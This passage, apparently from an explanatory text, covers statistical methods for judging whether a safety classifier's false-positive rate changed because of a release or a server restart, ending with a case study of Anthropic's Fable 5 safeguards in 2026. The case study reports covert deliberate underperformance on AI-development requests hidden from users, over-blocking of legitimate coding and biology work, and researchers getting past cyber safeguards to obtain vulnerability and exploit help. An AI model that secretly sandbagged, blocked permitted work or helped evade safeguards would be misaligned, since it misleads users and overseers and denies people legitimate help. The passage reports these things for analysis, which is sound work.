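The extra fall is about 1.6 times the prediction error. If the effects of restarts follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the release effect runs from a fall of 0.23 points to a rise of 0.03.

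A rank test does not assume that the falls are normally distributed. If the release had no effect, its night was just a twentieth restart, and its fall was equally likely to have any rank among the 20. One of the 19 earlier falls was at least as large as the release night's 0.40 points, so two of the 20 reached that size, and the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The restart explains about three-quarters of the first day's fall. The best single estimate of the release's effect is still 0.10 points, but that effect remains unproven.

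More history would barely narrow the range. With 100 past restarts instead of 19, the prediction error would still be 0.06 points, because the release happened on only one night, which had its own random variation. Explaining some of the variation between restarts would help more. If restarts lower the rate more when many users have high scores, the engineers can use the number of such users on the night of the release to make a more precise prediction.

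The fourth day gives a stronger test, because the restart's temporary effect has gone and the release effect is larger. Suppose that by the fourth day after the 19 earlier restarts, the rate had on average returned to its old level, again with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. The new version's rate is still 0.15 points below the old level, a difference of about 2.4 prediction errors. This would be fairly good evidence that something lasting changed that night. The engineers would still have to check the start-up files before attributing the drop to the new classifier.

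All these calculations assume that the restart on the release night resembled the others. A restart after a crash may follow hours of errors, and a restart one day after the previous one has little state to clear. Restarts from before a redesign of the risk scores may be useless for comparison. The engineers should decide which restarts to include before calculating anything, because leaving out the one restart with a large fall would lower the p-value from 0.10 to about 0.05.

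*Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) develops this idea in general form for economics. A discontinuity design is biased if something besides the treatment changes at the cutoff, and the paper uses data from other periods to remove that bias. Its example is the effect of fiscal laws on the debt of Italian municipalities.

*Meta-Analysis for Software Releases* (Knab, Nusenovich and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated process that compares each software update with historical data instead of a standard control group, because updating a program itself biases the comparison with a control group. The process sets a minimum number of users to measure and a limit on how far the new release may differ from past ones. This should reduce false alarms about effects that every update has. For a safety classifier, however, past restarts without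 a release are a better baseline than past releases, because a past release may have changed the false-positive rate by changing the classifier.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a measurement that the suspected cause could not have affected but other possible causes could have. If it changed, one of those other causes was probably involved.

Subjects that the release did not touch can help estimate the restart's effect. Suppose engineers change only the threshold for chemistry questions and restart the service. The false-positive rate falls from 3.0% to 1.6% for chemistry, but also from 0.50% to 0.35% for coding. The new threshold cannot explain the 30% fall for coding. If the restart also lowered the chemistry rate by 30%, that rate would have been 2.1% without the release, which leaves a fall of 0.5 percentage points for the new threshold to explain. This method works less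 well for a retrained classifier, because retraining on chemistry examples can also shift the scores of coding requests.

Servers that restarted without the release are a more direct control, and the logs sometimes show a few of them. The installation may have failed on those machines and left them on the old version. The change in their false-positive rate estimates the effect of the restart that night, and engineers can subtract it from the change on the servers that received the release, as in a staggered release. The engineers should first check that the control machines received ordinary traffic.

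A second detector that screens the same requests can reveal a change in the traffic. If it ran without interruption and also flagged fewer harmless requests that day, people were probably sending different requests. If it restarted along with the classifier, it can also be used to test for the restart effect, but only if it keeps similar state. A detector that judges each request separately would show no change after a restart, even if clearing the risk scores had lowered the classifier's false-positive rate.

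Leong uses negative controls to decide which alarms to believe. The experiment tests whether a monitor can detect a change in a safety classifier's scores. Each of 800 runs begins with 500 harmless prompts and then switches to 300 prompts of another kind, mostly harmful. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with those at the start and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Each run also has a negative control, a paired stream of harmless prompts with no switch.

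The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, but in 68 of them the alarm came before the switch. Counting only the other runs as detections gives a detection rate of 91.5%. In 45 runs the unchanged stream also set off an alarm, so Leong discounts those runs too, and the rate falls to 86.8%. An operator could apply the same rule to a release by trusting an alarm only if servers without the release raised none.

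The discount is probably too small. Leong set the alarm threshold using prompts that included those in the unchanged streams, so the false-alarm rates are not an independent check. The unchanged streams also ended after 500 prompts, which left less time for an alarm. In another of Leong's tests, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from more varied sources. A control that receives the service's real traffic is therefore safer than a threshold set on a less varied sample.

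### Forecasts from other services

When no single service or region makes a good comparison, an analyst can combine several. A synthetic control is an average of other series, weighted to closely follow the updated service's rate before the change. CausalImpact, a program that Brodersen and colleagues described in 2015, uses a forecasting model instead. It estimates how the service's rate moved with the other series before the change, then predicts what the later rate would have been without the change.

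Both methods require that the restart did not affect the comparison series. Suppose another region shares the risk-score memory, so the restart lowers its false-positive rate by 0.10 percentage points as well. If the two rates normally move together, the forecast for the updated service will be 0.10 points too low, and the fall of 0.40 points will be estimated as 0.30. The same error can arise if users move to the other region during the downtime. Even if the comparison series is unaffected, the estimate combines the effects of the release and the restart, so the engineers still have to subtract a restart effect measured another way.

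When Twitter's engineers used CausalImpact to study network delays, they first confirmed that their intervention had changed the delays, because otherwise there would have been nothing to analyse. The engineers of a safety service can likewise check whether the number of users with high scores dropped at the restart. If it stayed the same, cleared scores cannot explain the fall in the false-positive rate.

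### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a search for causes that was harder than the invented one, because several changes overlapped and their effects differed between users. It concerns the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, not false positives. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three faults:

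| Fault | Began | Effect | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | New routing from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

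The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong machines. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the routine change.

A complete timeline would have shown the load-balancing change close in time to the complaints, but an analyst who stopped there would have found only part of the cause, because the change enlarged a fault that was already more than three weeks old. Undoing the change would presumably have brought the share back towards 0.8%, not to zero. An interrupted time series with a break on 29 August would have had the same limitation.

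Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too, so some users reported serious problems while others saw none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted, although the share of requests misrouted was much smaller.

The compiler bug's history went back further, to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most likely next word when the temperature was zero. Steps in the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could give different answers for which word was most likely. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most likely words. That method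 sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Unrelated operations or switching on debugging tools could change the outcome, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and offers it through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the combined reports looked like random decline. Once engineers separate the reports by platform, they can use the unaffected platforms as negative controls. The corrupted output and the compiler bug did not affect the other companies' platforms, which points to Anthropic's own TPU servers. Misrouting did affect Bedrock, but never more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there.

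Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the company acknowledged that it had lacked a clear way to connect complaints to each of its recent changes. It has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

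### Assigning blame among many rollouts

Large cloud operators have automated this step because they make too many changes for people to compare by hand. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors updates to Microsoft's Azure cloud. At the time, Azure carried out more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received more than one on the same day.

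Gandalf first forecasts the normal number of each type of fault from the past 30 days and looks for large deviations. Each fault then votes for the updates that its machine received shortly before and vetoes those that arrived shortly afterwards, since an update cannot cause an earlier fault. If P is the number of votes for an update within some period and B is the number of vetoes, the update's score for that period is

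log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1)).

In an invented example, 40 machines fail after each of two updates. Only 3 had failed before the first update, so its score is log(38/4), or about 2.3. But 35 had failed before the second, so its score is log(6/36), or about −1.8, and Gandalf would flag the first as the likely cause. The system gives more weight to faults that soon follow an update and gradually stops flagging old updates. It also excludes an update if too small a share of the failing machines had received it.

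These rules cannot separate a release from its restart, because both reach the same machines at the same moment and so receive the same votes and vetoes. Engineers can set the weight of an expected symptom to zero, as they may for reboots during an operating system update. This prevents false alarms about the reboots but does not measure what else the reboots changed.

Li and colleagues report that 92.4% of Gandalf's alarms about updates to customers' machines and their software were correct, and that no bad update of this kind caused a major outage. For the services that manage the cloud, Gandalf filed 39 incidents, of which 2 were false alarms, and missed 2 real problems among more than 1,200 deployments. The paper reports a recall of 99.8% for these services. Recall usually means the share of real problems that a system catches, which would be 37 out of 39, or about 95%. The paper's figure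 seems to count all deployments.

One of Gandalf's mistakes resembles the trap in Anthropic's case. A faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a later update tried to use it, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. In another case, Gandalf correctly flagged an update, but the engineers dismissed the first warning as unrelated and continued the rollout. The same fault appeared in the next group of regions, and a closer look confirmed that the update was responsible.

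*FUNNEL* describes an automated tool for Internet services that searches performance measurements for sudden changes, then uses difference-in-differences to distinguish the effects of a software update from coincidences. For a safety classifier that keeps state, the comparison machines would have to restart at the same time as the updated ones, as a fresh baseline does.

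## Judging a published claim: Claude Fable 5's safeguards in 2026

People outside a company cannot replay its stored requests or restart its servers. They usually have only a sentence or two in an announcement, such as Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that an update had cut one kind of fallback by about 85%. The update was for Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic changed three times in two months. The model was offline for nearly three weeks of that time.

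### From the launch to the August update

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for dangerous uses, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, and send flagged requests to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards will catch some harmless requests, and says that they trigger, whether correctly or mistakenly, in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic published this figure on launch day, so it cannot describe the public's use of the model.

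Under one safeguard, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that after researchers protested, the company decided on 10 June to make these interventions visible. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

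On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

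The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic does not give a figure for the increase.

The biology update followed in August, and Anthropic described it in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026). The company says it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the rules that define what to block and retrained the classifier on new data based on them. In Anthropic's own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results, symptoms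 or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5.

### What else differed when Fable 5 returned

Fable 5 had been public for only three days before the suspension, so there was little ordinary use to compare with July. Several other things had also changed, including the platforms and subscription terms. Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) lists the platforms at launch. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted the original subscription terms, and Anthropic gives the July terms.

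| What differed | June | July | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifier | Launch version | Retrained | Fallback rate and complaints |
| Platforms | Anthropic's own, plus Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's | Anthropic's own, with the others to follow | Fallback rate, if cloud customers ask about different things |
| Usage terms | Included in subscriptions until 22 June | Up to half of weekly limits until 7 July, then paid credits | Fallback rate, if people save the model for harder work; complaints, if they pay extra and get a weaker model |
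| Search for weaknesses | Private testing and independent attempts | A new public programme for reporting ways around the cyber safeguards | Fallback rate, because the classifier correctly flags many attempts |
| Limits on AI-development requests | Hidden at first | Visible | Number of fallbacks that users can see |
| Expectations and press attention | Launch publicity and a dispute over hidden limits | Publicity about the ban and stricter safeguards | Mainly complaints |

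Fable 5 was available worldwide both times, apart from the missing cloud platforms. Articles about strict filters could also change the fallback rate slightly if they led readers to test the filters with odd questions.

The suspension lasted long enough to clear any short-term record of users' flags, such as the invented service's three-day risk scores. Anthropic does not say in its July announcement whether Fable 5's safeguards keep such records, so an outsider cannot tell whether this affected the false-positive rate.

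A comparison between June and August would include still more changes. For example, Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) records a fault on 21 July that the company fixed within an hour. The fault probably had little effect on a monthly average, but it could distort a comparison of single days.

### Complaints after the return

it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes complaints from Reddit and other forums. Programmers reported that routine tasks kept falling back to Opus 4.8, including a request to find unused lines in source code. People working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger a fallback. In Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary part of the language.

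These reports agree with Anthropic's warning about coding requests, and they are good evidence that the safeguards interrupted legitimate work. We can't calculate a fallback rate from them, because nobody counted the requests that went through and people without problems had little reason to post. With enough users, a forum can fill with complaints whether the rate is 1% or 10%.

Users can also describe their experience accurately and be wrong about its cause. Many thought the model itself had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the safeguards, reports that a rerun of BridgeBench, an outside benchmark, found the model unchanged. The classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

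### Why fewer fallbacks may not mean fewer mistakes

The number of fallbacks includes correct ones, so it can drop because fewer people ask dangerous questions or because the company decides to block fewer kinds of request.

Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive if the request falls outside the topics it means to block. Those topics include "dual-use" research, which could help either a drug developer or someone making a weapon. If a virologist's legitimate dual-use question is flagged and sent to Opus 5, Anthropic therefore doesn't count the flag as a false positive, although it is one under the broader definition used in the earlier sections.

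Suppose, in an invented case, that a classifier flags 1,000 coding requests a day:

| Type of request | Flags before | Flags after the company allows vulnerability searches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debugging | 500 | 500 |
| Searches for vulnerabilities | 400 | 0 |
| Building exploits | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

Fallbacks have fallen by 40% because the company changed its policy, not because the classifier got better at recognising ordinary debugging. If reviewers apply the old rules to both periods, they find 500 false positives in each. If they apply the new rules to both, the number falls from 900 to 500. The policy change has made the service more useful and may be a good decision, but programmers with ordinary bugs are blocked as often as before.

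The biology update narrowed the policy and, according to Anthropic, made the safeguards better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones. We can't tell from the 85% figure how much each change contributed. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could apply the narrower policy to the requests the old classifier flagged and count how many it would have allowed.

The launch figure of less than 5% counts sessions, whereas the August figure counts fallbacks, so multiplying one by the other would not give a new rate. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a conversation stays on Opus after a fallback until the user switches back. The original message may then trigger another fallback because it is still part of the conversation. One mistaken flag could therefore count as one affected session, several fallbacks or dozens of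 answers from Opus.

### Knowing the cause but not the size of the effect

Anthropic knows what it changed, which is strong evidence about the mechanism. A classifier retrained to let schoolwork through will very probably flag less of it, so an outsider has little reason to doubt that the August update reduced biology fallbacks. But an outsider can't tell from the retraining alone how large the reduction was in everyday use.

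Whether the 85% measures the effect of the update alone depends on what "in our testing" means. Anthropic may have replayed stored requests through both classifiers, run the two side by side, or counted live fallbacks before and after the update. In the last case, the 85% would also include the effects of any restart and of changes in what people asked.

People may also change their behaviour after an update. Someone whose biology questions kept going to a weaker model may have stopped asking them, then started again after hearing that the filter had improved. If people asked three times as many biology questions and the share that triggered a fallback fell by 85%, the number of fallbacks would fall by only 55%.

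A later benchmark shows that the cause of an effect can be clearer than its size. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to an earlier version of its cyber safeguards, which intervened on some tasks. paddo points out that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity.

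paddo also concludes that the gap is real because the standard error is about two points per model. But if the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and a gap of 5.1 points is only 1.8 times as large. Anthropic can see from its records that the safeguards interrupted some tasks, so they plausibly lowered the score, but the true cost could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. Because both models attempted the same tasks, a paired analysis might give a narrower range.

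### Sending the same harmless questions before and after

Outsiders can measure some things by sending the model a fixed set of questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects results from tests of Fable 5 run before the suspension. About 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8 in an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The rate depended heavily on the questions, and none of these figures estimates the rate in ordinary use.

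Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, give a rough minimum for how many harmless exam questions the safeguards blocked. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when they counted as failures. If both scores come from the same run, the difference is the share of questions that were blocked and that Opus answered correctly, so the safeguards blocked at least 37.6% of the set. Repeating the run after the biology update would have shown how far that share had dropped.

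In an invented example, a tester sends the same 200 harmless biology questions the day before an update and the day after. The system blocks 120 questions the first time and 30 the second, with 94 blocked only before the update and 4 only after it. The block rate falls by 45 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.8 points by the paired formula from the replay section. The system clearly treats these questions differently after the update, and new users or new labels can't explain the fall.

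The tester should start a new conversation for each question and turn off the memory feature, because Fable 5's checks also scan memories, files and search results. Sending each question several times would show how often the verdict changes by chance. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on Wednesday of launch week but got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, but two attempts at one question can't rule out random variation or a difference in context.

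Even with thousands of questions, such a test doesn't measure the false-positive rate for real users, who ask different things. It can show that the safeguards changed, but not whether the cause was the new classifier, a new threshold or an old edit that took effect at a restart. It also doesn't measure the detection rate. If the questions are public, the developer may have used them in training.

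A tester who didn't send the questions before an update can sometimes still find the old version running elsewhere. According to Anthropic's help page, the new biology classifier took effect on 6 August on the company's own platforms and was to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's later. Until then, an outsider could have sent the same questions on the same day to an updated platform and to one still using the old classifier. The tester would have needed to count refusals as well as fallbacks, because Anthropic's API returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback.

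### Eight questions for a published claim

The table applies eight questions to the main text of the July and August announcements.

| Question | July: cybersecurity | August: biology |
|---|---|---|
| Did both versions judge the same requests? | Not stated | Not stated; "in our testing" leaves it open |
| Did the same rules decide what was harmless? | Not stated | Anthropic discloses that it rewrote the blocking rules, but the 85% counts fallbacks, not mistakes |
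| Did both versions start with the same state? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Were the users the same? | No figure for harmless requests; Anthropic lists changes in platforms and terms | Not stated beyond "across our product surfaces" |
| Did both versions run at the same time? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What happened to the detection rate? | Over 99% for the reported technique; no overall rate | Anthropic checked that the classifier still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use research; no rate |
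| How uncertain is the figure? | No number of attempts or interval | "About 85%", with no number of requests or interval |
| What else changed? | The suspension, the platforms and the usage terms | The rules, the training data and the classifier |

Anthropic deserves credit for acknowledging a drawback in its July announcement. The announcement also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That is useful outside evidence about protection, but it does not show how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flagged. The figure of over 99% applies to one technique, and supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

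The August announcement is unusually open about the policy change and what the classifier still blocks. Its main weakness is that it doesn't give the size of the test. If the old classifier flagged 100 requests in the test and the new one still flagged 15 of them, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 77% to 91%. With 1,000 flagged requests and the same 85% reduction, it would run from about 83% to 87%. The announcement also gives no baseline, so an 85% reduction could mean a fall from 4% of sessions to 0.6%, or from 0.4% to 0.06%.

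### Later figures

Anthropic repeated the 85% figure on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1, but described it differently. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the biology safeguards "fire 85% less often" than at launch for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This is closer to a false-positive rate than the August wording, which covered all biology-related fallbacks. It also applies to a narrower group of questions, since a harmless question from a professional researcher would still go to Opus. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) omitted the limits to harmless requests and elementary topics, reporting that medical or biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions.

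The September announcement has a similar problem in its cybersecurity figures. Anthropic claims 60% fewer false positives in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users in another. The two reductions would be the same only if false positives and correct flags had fallen by the same proportion. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, as in the invented coding example.

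Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on three of Anthropic's products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only two kinds of block, cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* describes the 55% as a drop in "unneeded" blocks, rather than in all blocks. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but neither article gives a detection rate.

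The September cybersecurity figures and the November figures also compare different models, whereas the August update changed the classifier for an existing model. A new model can change how often a classifier flags harmless requests, as Shire and Kim found for probes. It would therefore be wrong to combine the two 60% reductions into a total of 84%. The first is an average per session in Claude Code and includes a policy change, while the second covers blocks in three products during early testing.
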